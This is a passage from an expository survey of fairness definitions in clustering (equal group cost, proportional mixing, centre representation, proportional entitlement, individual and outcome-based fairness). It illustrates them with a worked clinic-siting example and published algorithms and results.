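| Dataset | Group with the higher cost | Largest gap under Lloyd's algorithm | Gap under Fair-Lloyd | Largest rise in overall k-means cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Women | 15% | None | 2.2% |
| Photographs | Women | 11% | 1% or less | 4.1% |
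| Credit card clients | Less educated people | 12% | None | 0.3% |

The gaps by race were much larger. In the census data, the average cost for Asian and Pacific Islander people was up to four times that for White people. With five racial groups, Fair-Lloyd equalised the costs only as the number of clusters grew.

In a census dataset, a gap of 15% means that the centres describe women's records less accurately than men's. The gap is not in itself a harm, because nobody has to travel the distance to a centre, but it matters if somebody uses the centre in place of a person's own record. Ghadiri and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses services or adverts for a whole cluster from the customer profile at its centre. If that profile fits the women in the cluster less well than the men, the women may get less suitable offers.

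Abbasi and colleagues found that the relative size of the groups affects which group the centres serve better. They clustered bank clients around three centres with ordinary k-median. With 150 married and 150 single clients, the average distance to the nearest centre was 596 for married people and 730 for single people. With 50 married and 250 single clients, the averages were 948 and 665. A local search that repeatedly swapped centres to lower the larger average changed the second pair to about 749 and 739.

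They also measured how proportional mixing changes these averages. In samples of census and bank records, it raised the average for the worse-served group by only about 2%. In a dataset of iris flowers described by their petals, the average for one species rose elevenfold. Mixing harms a group when the groups are far apart, as they are on the road, and does almost no harm when they overlap.

### Whether some groups are simply harder to serve

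A scattered group may have long journeys even if every clinic is placed to suit it. Abbasi and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, which divides a group's cost by the lowest cost it could have if all $k$ centres were placed for that group alone.

The two measures can rank plans differently. Suppose the lowest possible average distance to a centre is 5 km for a rural group and 1 km for an urban group. One plan gives them averages of 6 km and 1.2 km, and another gives 5.5 km and 4 km. The second plan is better on the absolute measure, because its largest average is lower. The first is better on the relative measure, because both groups are 20% above their best, while the second plan leaves the urban group at four times its best. Abbasi and colleagues argue informally that no clustering can equalise both measures unless the groups have the same best cost or everyone can have a cost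 of zero. Choosing between the measures therefore requires deciding whether living far apart is a disadvantage that the planner should make up for.

When the planner can also afford more centres, Abbasi and colleagues add an equal share of the cost of opening centres to each person's distance. On the road, a third clinic would end all travel. If opening a clinic counts the same as $f$ km of travel, minimising the overall total justifies the third clinic only when $f$ is below 18, while minimising the larger group average justifies it whenever $f$ is below 30.

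### How close an algorithm can get

A simple way to get a guarantee is to weight each person by one divided by the size of their group, then run an ordinary clustering algorithm. This minimises the sum of the group averages. With $m$ groups, the sum is at least as large as the largest average and at most $m$ times as large, so the approximation factor is $m$ times that of the ordinary algorithm. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of groups grows, and while it is good for two groups, it is poor for fifty.

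Linear programming does not immediately do better. Abbasi and colleagues give an example with $m$ people, each in their own group and all at distance $D$ from each other, but only $m-1$ centres. A linear program can open a fraction $1-1/m$ of a centre at every person, so each group's cost is only $D/m$. If centres must be whole, one person has no centre at their location, and that group's cost is $D$. The program's estimate is too low by a factor of $m$.

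Makarychev and Vakilian (2021), in *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering*, added a limit on how far the program may send each person. To find the limit, they guess a budget for the largest group cost, then draw a circle around the person just wide enough that some group would use up the budget if everyone inside had to travel the circle's radius. Any solution within the budget has a centre within twice that radius of the person, because otherwise everyone in the circle would have to travel more than the radius and some group would exceed the budget. With these limits, the approximation factor grows only like $\log m/\log\log m$, even if the groups overlap. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

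A planner who can open a few extra centres can do much better. For k-median, *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering* (2022) gives a method that opens at most one extra centre per group and keeps the largest group average within about 9.9 times the best possible with $k$ centres. When $k$ is small, Vakilian's survey reports a factor of about 3 with no extra centres, but the running time grows exponentially with $k$.

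The same mathematical problem had already appeared in 2010 without any connection to fairness. Operations researchers wanted sites that would work tolerably well in each of several possible scenarios, which correspond to the groups here.

### Between the average and the worst case

Looking only at the worst-served group can be extreme when there are many groups. Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2021), in *Approximating Fair Clustering with Cascaded Norm Objectives*, study a family of objectives that covers the ground in between. In the k-median case, let $A_h$ be the average cost for group $h$. The objective is

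$$\left(\sum_h A_h^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the sum of the group averages. As $q$ grows, the worst-served groups count for more, and in the limit only the largest average matters. Suppose one plan gives three groups averages of 1, 1 and 6 km, and another gives 4, 4 and 5 km. The first plan has the lower value at $q=1$, 2 and 3, and the second has the lower value from $q=4$ onwards. Compared with the first plan, the second reduces the worst-served group's average by 1 km and increases each of the others by 3 km. Choosing $q$ means deciding whether that is a fair exchange, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one value to another.

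### Fairness inside each cluster

A group's average over the whole population can hide bad service in one place if the group is served well in another. Simoes, Deepak P and MacCarthaigh (2024), in *Towards Fairer Centroids in k-means Clustering*, point out that equal-cost clustering may make things worse. If a group does badly in one cluster, the algorithm can compensate by moving the centre of a distant, unrelated cluster closer to the group's members there, which leaves the other group in that distant cluster worse served.

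Their method, Fair-Centroid, looks for the worst-served group in each cluster separately and adds up those groups' average costs:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\ \max_h\ \frac{1}{|C_i^h|}\sum_{j\in C_i^h} d(j,i)^2,$$

where $C_i^h$ is the set of people from group $h$ in cluster $i$. The full objective combines this sum with the ordinary k-means cost, using a weight that the analyst chooses. Starting from an initial set of clusters, the algorithm goes through the people one at a time, moves anyone whose transfer would lower the objective, and then adjusts the centres.

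In an earlier version, *Cluster-level Group Representativity Fairness in k-means Clustering* (2022), the same researchers measured the gap between the best- and worst-served groups within each of five clusters. For sex in the census data, the gap averaged 25% under k-means, 25% under Fair-Lloyd and 9% under their method. For race, it fell from 81% to 32%. The overall squared distance from points to their centres rose by 24% for sex and 12% for race, far more than Ghadiri and colleagues reported for Fair-Lloyd.

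The group served worst overall also fared worse under this method than under ordinary k-means, by 24% in the test on sex. Simoes and colleagues accept this, arguing that helping that group further could harm a different group that is worst off in another cluster. Their argument seems reasonable when the clusters are separate towns with separate clinics, but it is harder to defend when the clusters are only an analyst's way of summarising one population.

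Distance to the centre may not be the only thing that matters. Karra, Papanikou and colleagues (2026), in *UniFair*, consider people who are close to the boundary between two clusters. A small error in such a person's record could put them in the other cluster, and perhaps give them a different offer from the bank. If one group lives mostly near the boundaries, its treatment is less stable, even if both groups are equally close to their centres. The squared distance from a point to the boundary is

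$$\frac{(d_2^2-d_1^2)^2}{4D^2},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres, and $D$ is the distance between those two centres. UniFair adds the largest group cost to the k-means cost and subtracts the smallest group average of this boundary distance, with a weight on each.

In the road example, UniFair breaks a tie between two plans that equal-cost clustering rates equally. With clinics at km 0 and km 10, the boundary is at km 5, and the average squared distance to it is 13 for Blue households and 25 for Red. With clinics at km 4 and km 10, the boundary is at km 7, and the averages are 29 and 9. UniFair would choose the first plan because its smaller average, 13, is higher than the second plan's, 9. It is not obvious that distance from the boundary matters here, since a household halfway between two clinics has lost nothing. The measure makes more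 sense for data analysis, where crossing a boundary can change a decision.

In tests on census, student, bank and credit card data, Karra and colleagues found that moving the worst-placed group away from the boundaries sometimes slightly raised the largest group cost, and that lowering that cost sometimes brought people slightly closer to a boundary. The two aims are therefore distinct, but they did not conflict much in these datasets.

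### Choosing centres from every group

Centre representation is a requirement on who the centres are. *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2019) considers the case where a small set of items stands for a large one. Someone searching for pictures of doctors, for instance, might see ten images chosen from ten thousand. Each image shown is a centre and represents the other images in its cluster. If all ten show men, the user gets a false impression of the profession, even if every picture left out is close to one that is shown.

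The rule fixes the number $k_h$ of centres from each group, with the numbers adding up to $k$:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{j}\ d(j,S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S\cap C^h|=k_h\ \text{ for every group } h.$$

Requiring an exact number of centres from each group can make the clustering much worse, so later researchers let each group supply any number between a lower and an upper limit. *FPT Approximations for Fair Sum of Radii with Outliers* (2026) treats a range of two to four, for example, as two compulsory centres and two optional ones.

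The best known approximation factor for the exact version is 3. *On the Hardness of Approximation of the Fair k-Center Problem* (2026) describes an algorithm that achieves this by first picking candidate centres without looking at groups, then exchanging them for nearby points from the required groups. Suppose the best permitted solution puts everyone within $r$ of a centre. The algorithm picks candidates more than $2r$ apart until everyone is within $2r$ of one. No two candidates can share a centre in the best solution, so each has its own permitted replacement within $r$. Everyone is therefore within $3r$ of a replacement, which gives the factor of 3.

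If the health service must choose one site where a Blue household lives and one where a Red household lives, the Red site must be at km 10. The Blue site goes at km 0 or km 4, just as under equal-cost clustering, and the total is again 24 km.

This agreement depends on where the households happen to live. If a fourth Red household moved to km 0, the health service could name that address as its Red site, put the Blue site at km 4, and satisfy the rule without moving a clinic. The three Red households at km 10 would still travel 6 km each. The rule only restricts which groups the centres come from, so a household can still be far away from its own group's centre. Equal-cost clustering would still put a clinic at km 10.

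Centre representation is a sensible rule when people see the centres, as in search results, or when the centres represent other people, as on a citizens' panel. It is a poor rule for placing clinics, because patients gain nothing from which demographic group the household next door to a clinic belongs to.

### Separate clinics and unequal journeys

*Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025) objects that equal-cost clustering does not take into account which groups end up together. On the road, all twelve Blue households use one clinic and all three Red households use the other, at km 10. If the health service later cuts the opening hours at km 10, only Red households will be worse off.

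Supporters can reply that the segregation comes from where people live, and that sending Blue households to km 10 would not shorten anyone's trip. They can also broaden the definition of cost. For polling places, Abbasi and colleagues suggest counting waiting time as well as distance, and they let the planner limit how many people each site serves. If each clinic can serve only eight households and the possible sites are km 0, km 4 and km 10, the best plan opens clinics at km 0 and km 10 and sends four of the Blue households at km 4 to the km 10 clinic. The Blue average rises to 2.67 km, and the second clinic happens to serve both groups. But a planner can include only differences known in advance, so proportional mixing still protects better against an unexpected cut.

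A Blue household might instead complain that equal-cost clustering, despite its name, leaves Blue households with an average trip of 2 km and Red households with none. If the health service could also build between the three places where people live, it could equalise the averages by putting the second clinic at km 8. The Blue households at km 4 would then be 4 km from either clinic, so the Blue average would stay at 2 km while the Red average rose to 2 km, and nobody would gain. Abbasi and colleagues do not require equality, because a planner can always achieve it by serving everyone badly.

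However, the formula alone does not rule out km 8, because the largest average is 2 km in both plans. The health service also needs a rule for ties, such as choosing the plan with the lower second-largest average. For k-means with two groups, Ghadiri and colleagues proved that Fair-Lloyd avoids this problem once the clusters are fixed, because no other set of centres with the same largest average gives either group a lower cost.

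## The view that fairness is owed to individuals or to any large enough set of people

Every rule so far starts from a list of who belongs to which group. If the health service does not know which households are Red, it cannot check the mix at each clinic or compare the groups' average trips. Labels may be missing, or the law may restrict collecting them. Some researchers think the list is the wrong starting point even when one exists, because the labels may not match the people who lose out, such as night workers or families without a car.

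A rule about groups also guarantees nothing to any one member. Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern (2020), in *A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering*, point out that a clustering can represent women equally in every cluster and still suit no particular woman. Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, separate definitions that use demographic information from those that ignore it. Under the second kind, who has a claim depends on where people are and how many of them there are.

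### A centre for any *n*/*k* people

Entitlement comes from Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*. If $k$ centres serve $n$ people, each centre serves $n/k$ people on average, so any $n/k$ people have a claim to one centre between them. A choice of centres $S$ is unfair if there is a set $T$ of at least $n/k$ people, and an unused site $y$, with

$$d(i,y)<d(i,S)\quad\text{for every } i\in T.$$

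The members of $T$ need not have anything in common except a site they would all prefer. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) gives the example of a moderator choosing which audience questions to put to a speaker. With 50 people and time for five questions, any ten people have a complaint if they would all rather hear the same unchosen question than any of the five.

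Sometimes every choice leaves somebody with a complaint. In an example from Chen and colleagues' paper, two villages far apart each have three residents and three possible clinic sites, and three clinics will open in total. With six people and three clinics, the threshold is two people. One village gets at most one clinic, and the distances within it are as follows.

| Resident | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
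|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 km | 1 km | 2 km |
| B | 2 km | 4 km | 1 km |
| C | 1 km | 2 km | 4 km |

If the clinic is at X, residents A and B both prefer Z. If it is at Z, A and C both prefer Y, and if it is at Y, B and C both prefer X. Three voters ranking three candidates can produce the same kind of cycle.

Researchers therefore count a complaint only if the new site would cut the distance for every member of the set by a factor of more than $\alpha$. In the village, each move would halve the trips of the two people who want it, so no $\alpha$ below 2 can rule out complaints in every case.

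### How greedy capture works

Chen and colleagues also gave an algorithm, greedy capture, that always achieves $\alpha=1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41.

1. Draw a circle around every possible site and let all the circles grow at the same speed.
2. When a circle contains $n/k$ people who have no centre yet (rounded up), open a centre there and assign them to it.
3. Keep the circles growing. When the circle of an open centre reaches somebody without a centre, assign that person to it.
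4. Stop when everyone has a centre.

Each opening uses up at least $n/k$ people, so the algorithm never opens more than $k$ centres.

To see where $1+\sqrt2$ comes from, suppose that a set $T$ of at least $n/k$ people would all prefer an unused site $y$. Let $r$ be the distance from $y$ to the farthest member of $T$. The circle around $y$ covered all of $T$ by the time its radius reached $r$. Since the algorithm did not open $y$, some member $i$ must already have had a centre $x$ within distance $r$. Let $t = d(i,y)/r$, which is between 0 and 1.

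- Member $i$ is at most $r$ from $x$ and exactly $tr$ from $y$. Moving to $y$ shortens this person's trip by a factor of at most $1/t$.
- The farthest member could reach $x$ by way of $y$ and then $i$, a distance of at most $r+tr+r$. Moving to $y$, at distance $r$, shortens this trip by a factor of at most $2+t$.

Everyone in $T$ has to gain by more than $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be less than the smaller of these two factors. The first factor falls as $t$ rises and the second grows. They are equal when $1/t=2+t$, which gives $t=\sqrt2-1$ and a value of $1+\sqrt2$ for both.

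On the clinic road, the threshold is 15/2 rounded up, or eight households. When the circles reach 4 km, those around km 0 and km 4 each contain all twelve Blue households, and the algorithm opens one of the two sites. The three Red households are too few for it to open another. If the clinic is at km 4, nobody has a valid complaint. If it is at km 0, the Blue households at km 4 and the Red households, nine in all, would prefer km 4. The guarantee still allows km 0, because the move would shorten the Red trips only from 10 km to 6 km, a factor of 1.67. Either way, the health service can place the second clinic wherever it likes.

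### Seven years between 2 and 2.41

The factor depends partly on how distance is measured. Micha and Shah (2020), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, proved that greedy capture achieves a factor of 2 when distance is measured in a straight line and a centre can go anywhere. The people who live much closer to $y$ than to $x$ then fit into a smaller circle than the general argument assumes, so the algorithm reaches them sooner. This advantage disappears when distance is measured along a street grid, where greedy capture can do as badly as $1+\sqrt2$.

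Micha and Shah also found that exact fairness is always possible on a road network without loops if every point on the network is a possible site. On a single road, opening a centre at every $n/k$-th person from one end is enough. In the open plane, exact fairness may be impossible. In some examples there, no algorithm can achieve a factor below 1.155, or below 1.4 with street-grid distance.

For distances in general, nobody narrowed the gap between 2 and 2.41 until June 2026, when Cookson and colleagues raised the lower end to 2.1508. They used a computer to search for circles of preference like the one in the village. They kept the search manageable by considering cases with only one centre to place, which a majority could reject. They proved that combining enough distant copies of any such example produces an example for the original rule. In the one-centre case, a factor of 2 is always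 enough with three or four possible sites, but five sites can require 2.0775 and six can require 2.1019.

In August the same researchers settled the case where a centre can go wherever a person lives. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) proves that a factor of 2 is always possible in this case, and earlier examples rule out anything smaller. ChatGPT-5.6-Sol generated the proof, which the researchers checked and rewrote. The proof first spreads fractions of centres over the sites so that no set of people could do better with its own share, then turns the fractions into whole centres. This shows that a good choice exists, but it is still unclear whether a computer can find one quickly.

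### A centre within everyone's neighbourhood

Under the entitlement view, sets of people have claims, but Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, give a claim to each person. They argue that a city resident can reasonably expect a hospital within a mile, but someone in the countryside cannot. City residents, especially in dense and poor neighbourhoods, are also less likely to have a car.

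Their condition uses a person's neighbourhood radius, the distance within which $n/k$ people live, including the person:

$$NR(i)=\min\{r:\ \text{at least } n/k \text{ people live within } r \text{ of } i\}.$$

The condition is that $d(i,S)\le NR(i)$ for every person $i$. Kellerhals and Peters also require that a centre can be placed wherever a person lives, since otherwise a secluded village with no possible site could never get a centre. They prove that any clustering that nearly meets this condition also nearly meets entitlement, and vice versa.

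Again, this standard cannot always be met exactly. Suppose twelve people live at the corners of three squares that are far apart and have 1 km sides, and four centres are available. Each person's three nearest people, counting the person, live within 1 km, so each is owed a centre within that distance. But at least one square gets at most one centre, and the person at the corner opposite that centre has to walk 2 km along the sides. Jung and colleagues proved that a short algorithm can always give each person a centre within twice the distance they are owed.

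1. Among the people still on the list, choose the one with the smallest neighbourhood radius and open a centre $s$ at that person's home.
2. Remove everyone whose distance from $s$ is at most their own radius plus the radius of $s$.
3. Repeat until the list is empty.

The circles around the chosen people do not overlap, and each contains at least $n/k$ people, so there are at most $k$ of them. Anyone the algorithm removes has a radius at least as large as that of $s$, and so lives within twice their own radius of a centre. Cookson and colleagues use nearly the same procedure to turn fractions into whole centres, but they require each circle to contain enough of the fractional centres, where Jung and colleagues require enough people.

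Meeting the condition does not by itself keep total travel low. *Individually Fair Facility Location* (Dabas, Khuller and Maiti, 2026) cites a k-median method that sends nobody more than three times their radius and keeps total travel within about 7.1 times that of the best fair solution. The paper studies a planner who pays for each site instead of having a fixed number of sites. Its algorithm keeps the cost within 1.725 times the best fair cost, again with trips of up to three times the radius.

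They also proved that no fast deterministic algorithm can lower that factor of three while keeping the cost within a constant factor, unless P = NP. In the hard cases, every site is either 1 km or 3 km from each client, and everyone's radius is 1 km. Stretching the radius to 2.9 km gives no client a new option, so the algorithm would still have to solve a covering problem known to be hard. But in Dabas and colleagues' tests on real data, over 99.8% of clients had a site within their original radius, and nobody had to go beyond 1.5 times that radius.

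### Treating similar people alike

Other researchers start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed for classification in 2012. The mixed plan for the clinics breaks this principle because it sends one Red household farther than its two neighbours at the same spot.

Anderson, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering*, deal with this by means of a lottery. Each person $i$ receives a set of probabilities $\mu_i$ over the centres, and the rule is

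$$D(\mu_i,\mu_j)\le F(i,j)\quad\text{for every two people } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and $F$ how much the two people differ. Neighbours at the same spot must have the same chances. Under a lottery version of the mixed plan, each Red household would have a one in three chance of going to km 0, and each Blue household at km 0 a one in three chance of going to km 4. The expected total would still be 30 km.

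Anderson and colleagues accept that one household would still lose each draw. They have repeated decisions in mind, such as a series of product recommendations, where good and bad luck even out over time. A household that has to register with one clinic for years benefits much less from a fair chance.

Chakrabarti, Dickerson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Notion of Individually Fair Clustering*, compare distances instead. Under their rule, equitable distance, nobody may be more than $\alpha$ times as far from their centre as any person similar to them is from theirs:

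$$d(j,\phi(j))\le\alpha\, d(j',\phi(j'))\quad\text{for every } j' \text{ similar to } j.$$

In a weaker version, people compare themselves with the average of those similar to them. Both versions can always be satisfied when $\alpha$ is at least 2, but not always for smaller $\alpha$. The price of fairness has no upper limit.

The rule can produce equality by making nearly everyone worse off. Dickerson and colleagues describe two pairs of close neighbours with a fifth person halfway between the pairs. If a centre is placed at one neighbour's home, that neighbour's distance is zero. The rule limits the other neighbour's distance to a multiple of zero, so even a short distance breaks it. The best solution the rule allows assigns all five people to the middle, far from both pairs. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that the people affected would understand such a definition or agree with it.

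Kleindessner and colleagues require that each person be at least as close, on average, to the other members of their own cluster as to the members of any other cluster. In their example, a shop sends the same coupons to every customer in a cluster, so a customer grouped with very different people gets coupons of little use. Such a clustering always exists when the points lie on a line, but it may not exist in two dimensions. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general, even for two clusters.

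Sending every household on the road to its nearest clinic passes this test wherever the clinics are. The mixed plan fails it only for the three households it sends to a more distant clinic. For instance, the Red household assigned to the clinic at km 0 lives 10 km from that clinic's other patients, but only 5.6 km on average from the patients of the clinic at km 4.

### Three households out of fifteen

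A claim to a clinic takes eight households, and there are three Red ones.

| Clinics at | Who would prefer the unused site | Their trip | Their neighbourhood radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 and km 4 | Three Red households | 6 km | 6 km |
| km 0 and km 10 | Six Blue households at km 4 | 4 km | 4 km |
| km 4 and km 10 | Six Blue households at km 0 | 4 km | 4 km |

Every pair of sites satisfies both entitlement and the neighbourhood condition, so the Red households have no complaint against the original plan. Three households would be enough to claim a clinic only if the health service were opening at least five.

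Living farther away would not strengthen their case. If the Red households were at km 100, they would have to go as far as km 4 to find eight households, so their neighbourhood radius would be 96 km. A clinic at km 4 would still count as in their neighbourhood.

The main objection to both conditions is that a minority below the threshold gets no protection, however badly the centres serve it. An example that Jung and colleagues use against ordinary clustering illustrates this. Two people live at km 0, two at km 1, and one person lives alone 100 km away in each direction. There are three centres. Under all three standard objectives, each isolated person gets a centre and one of the pairs has to travel 1 km. This violates the neighbourhood condition, because each pair has a radius of zero, and it also violates entitlement. Each pair must have its own centre, so one of the isolated people has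 to travel about 100 km to save two others a trip of 1 km.

Defenders of this view reply that the number of people is a neutral basis for claims. Three Blue households at km 10 would have no claim either, whereas equal-cost clustering would open a clinic there even for a single Red household. Micha and Shah imagine a city of 10,000 people and, far away, ten villages of 100 people each, with eleven parks to build. A standard algorithm such as k-means would give the city one park and each village its own. Under a principle they call equal entitlement, 1,000 people have a claim to one park, so the city gets ten and the villages share the eleventh. If the city is also poorer than the villages, the rule helps a disadvantaged group without anyone having to identify it.

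This reply answers a charge of bias better than a charge of neglect. A rule that ignores colour can still leave the same community without a clinic each time, because that community is always too small to qualify. Even size is not always enough, since a minority of a thousand people scattered across a city may never agree on a site, while a thousand in one district easily could.

Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Cookson and colleagues prove their result for a stricter version of entitlement, the Droop quota, in which any set of more than $n/(k+1)$ people has a claim. For the clinics, $n/(k+1)$ is five, so six households are enough. Each set of six Blue households can now claim a clinic at its own location, and the only plan that passes is the original one, with clinics at km 0 and km 4. Both thresholds ignore colour, but lowering the threshold from eight to six rules out a clinic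 at km 10, which the higher threshold allows.

### Where the distances come from

All these definitions take the distances as given. Suppose the Red households have no cars and take twice as long to travel each kilometre. Measuring distance in minutes would double both their trip to km 4 and their neighbourhood radius, so they would still have no complaint.

In data analysis, the distances depend on which facts somebody recorded and how much weight each gets. Dickerson and colleagues complain that papers on fair clustering often do not explain these choices. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the distance used for the clustering is also a natural measure of how similar two people are. But suppose a bank's records include gaps in employment. A woman who took maternity leave may then look very different from a man who is just as likely to repay a loan. A rule that protects only similar people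 would let the bank treat the two differently, because the measure of similarity would itself be biased. Proportional mixing avoids this particular problem because it does not depend on distances.

Anderson and colleagues' algorithm accepts any measure of similarity, so the bank could use a better one, but somebody would first have to decide that gaps for maternity leave should not count. The bank would also need to know which clients were women to check whether the new measure still placed them too far from comparable men.

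## The view that fairness belongs to outcomes and welfare

A bank's clients care less about which cluster they are in than about whether they get the loan. The definitions so far depend on who shares a cluster or how far people are from their centres, which can be measured before anybody acts on the clustering. Some researchers would rather judge a clustering by what people end up with. On the narrower version of this view, only the decisions based on the clusters matter. On the broader version, so does anything else that makes a clustering good or bad for the people in it, including their distance from their centres.

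In *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P (2020) describes a government job that attracts far more applications than anyone can read, as often happens in populous developing countries. The employer clusters the applications by features relevant to suitability, perhaps into hundreds of clusters. Somebody then reads one typical application from each cluster and marks it "shortlist", "reject" or "scrutinise further", and the mark applies to everyone in that cluster. The uncertain clusters go through another round, or staff read those applications one by one, until each applicant is either on the shortlist or not.

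Suppose half of the applicants are women. Proportional mixing would require each of the hundreds of clusters to be half female, although the outcome depends only on who is shortlisted and who is not. If the employer shortlists one cluster of 70 men and 30 women and another of 30 men and 70 women, the shortlist is balanced. Making each cluster half female would mean swapping 20 men from the first with 20 women from the second. The shortlist would stay the same, but those 40 applicants would be grouped with people they resemble less. Deepak P calls this a "needlessly constrained problem".

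The algorithm forms the clusters before anyone knows which of them the employer will shortlist. Deepak P suggests two ways around this problem. The employer could rerun the clustering after each decision, with a new target for the remaining applicants that makes up for any imbalance so far. Or the algorithm could list pairs of clusters that should receive the same decision because their imbalances cancel out, like the two above.

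### Mixing each outcome

Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Labeled Clustering*, turned this idea into a formal rule. An ordinary algorithm picks the centres, and somebody inspects each centre and gives it a label, such as "hire" or "reject". The algorithm then decides afresh who goes to which centre. If $\ell(i)$ is the label of centre $i$, the rule for every label $L$ and every group $h$ is

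$$l_h^L\sum_{i:\,\ell(i)=L}|C_i|\ \le\ \sum_{i:\,\ell(i)=L}|C_i^h|\ \le\ u_h^L\sum_{i:\,\ell(i)=L}|C_i|.$$

These are the same limits that Bera and colleagues used, except that all clusters with the same label count as one. The limits can differ between labels, so an employer could set them for the shortlist alone. The employer can also limit how many people receive each label, for instance if there are only 200 interview slots.

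This rule is easier to compute than proportional mixing. The number of Red people a cluster may contain depends on the cluster's size, which is unknown until the algorithm has assigned everyone. With only two labels, the algorithm can try every possible shortlist size. Fixing the size also fixes the limits, so a shortlist of 200 might need between 36 and 44 Red people. Assigning people within those limits is a minimum-cost flow problem, like the one that produces fairlets, which a computer can solve exactly without splitting anyone between centres.

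With $m$ labels and $n$ people, there are at most $n^{m-1}$ combinations of sizes to try. Trying them all is feasible for two or three labels but infeasible for hundreds. Proportional mixing falls in the second group because each cluster counts as a separate label.

For two labels and exact population shares, Esmaeili and colleagues give a faster method.

1. Send everyone to the nearest centre with the label "reject".
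2. Work out how much closer each person would be to the nearest centre with the label "hire".
3. Move people across in the smallest fair batches, such as one man and one woman, choosing those in each group for whom the move saves the most distance.
4. Stop when another batch would no longer lower the total. (If there are limits on the size of the shortlist, the algorithm also has to stay within them.)

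They tested the rule on 32,561 census records with five racial groups. They imagined an advert for an expensive product, which would go to clusters whose centres had capital gains of at least 1,100. The price of fairness was as low as 1.0059, while Bera and colleagues' method, which mixes every cluster, had a price as high as 1.7. These figures compare the new method's best result with the older method's worst, and the difference was smaller on credit card data. The speed advantage is clearer, since the new method took less than 90 seconds on 500,000 records and the older one took about half an hour.

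This rule changes who gets an interview, whereas mixing two clusters that the employer will shortlist anyway does not. It mostly moves people who were almost as close to a centre with the other label. Deepak P notes that fairness adjustments rarely affect people at random. In methods based on k-means, they probably affect people at the edges of clusters. If most applicants have either no career break or a long one, those with a medium break could end up in either cluster. With fairlets, people with nobody similar in the other group lose out, because the algorithm pairs them with somebody very different. Researchers usually report how far a result falls short of perfect fairness, but Deepak P found that they had not examined who bears the shortfall.

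Sometimes the planner can choose the labels too, for example when a health service decides which clinics get better equipment. A mixing rule alone is then easy to satisfy, because the planner can give every centre the same label. Adding limits on how many people or centres receive each label makes the problem NP-hard.

Esmaeili and colleagues avoid this by sending everyone to their nearest centre and drawing the centres' labels at random. On the clinic road, a coin toss could decide whether the only heart specialist works at km 0 or km 4. Every household would have an even chance of access, and total travel would stay at 18 km. But the three Red households all use the clinic at km 4, so either all of them would have access to the specialist or none would.

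### What mixing does to later steps

In data analysis, the outcome often depends on further calculations that may assume the members of a cluster are similar. A mixed cluster can break that assumption. Dickerson and colleagues give an example in which an analyst searches for outliers, the records that look abnormal. In a version with 1,000 people, 450 Red and 450 Blue people have nearly identical records, 50 more Red people differ from them slightly, and 50 more Blue people differ greatly from everyone else. With three centres, ordinary clustering puts everybody close to a centre. If every cluster must be half Red, the 50 distant Blue people cannot have a cluster to themselves. An optimal mixed clustering can leave all 50 far from their centre, and an analyst who looks for long distances would flag only those 50 as abnormal.

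Measuring the distance to the nearest centre instead of the assigned one may not help, because the algorithm may not have put any centre near those 50 people. A simpler solution, which Dickerson and colleagues also mention, is to look for outliers in an ordinary clustering. The analyst would then keep two clusterings of the same people for different purposes.

Equitable distance, the rule that nobody may be much farther from their centre than similar people are from theirs, can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are two large sets of records, identical within each set, with a centre at each, and a few odd records some distance from the second set. Nearly everyone is at distance zero from their centre, and the rule forbids the odd records from being so much farther from theirs. In Dickerson and colleagues' example, the fair solution keeps both centres but assigns the people at each centre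 to the other one. Everybody is then far from their centre, so the odd records' distances no longer stand out.

Analysts also cluster people so they can use a simpler prediction method within each cluster. Dickerson and colleagues construct a dataset with three ordinary clusters, where a separate straight dividing line in each predicts everyone's result without error. Mixing Red and Blue equally in every cluster combines people who need different lines, so the predictions get worse. If the analyst is predicting who will repay a loan, the mixing could lead a lender to refuse members of both groups.

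A later decision can treat groups unequally even when each cluster has the right mix. Under the mixed plan for the clinics, both clinics have one Red household for every four Blue. Suppose each clinic then offers home visits to patients within 5 km. Every Blue household is within 4 km of its clinic, so all of them qualify. The nearest Red household is 6 km away, so none do. The visiting rule doesn't depend on colour, but the mixed plan has assigned the Red households to clinics farther away.

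Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showing that a sequence of fair algorithms need not be fair as a whole. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* therefore advises practitioners to check fairness where they use the clusters, and to record which attributes and groups they chose. None of this counts much against mixing when belonging to the cluster is itself the benefit, as in a school.

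### Combining distance with what a cluster brings

The broader view starts from utility, a measure of how good a result is for a person. Dickerson and colleagues write person $j$'s utility as

$$u_j(S,\phi)=f_j\big(d(j,\phi(j)),\ L(\phi,j)\big).$$

The first input is the distance to the assigned centre. The second, $L$, is what a person gets from being in the cluster, such as the quality of a school or the pay of the advertised jobs. $L$ can also depend on who else is in the cluster, since some families want a diverse school. For a given $L$, a longer distance always lowers utility. Each person has their own function $f_j$, because some people would travel farther than others for a better school.

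Welfare-centric clustering defines a group's welfare as its members' average utility, and picks the clustering that makes the lowest group average as high as possible. It doesn't need a fixed mix of groups in each cluster or a limit on distance, because other gains in utility can make up for a longer distance.

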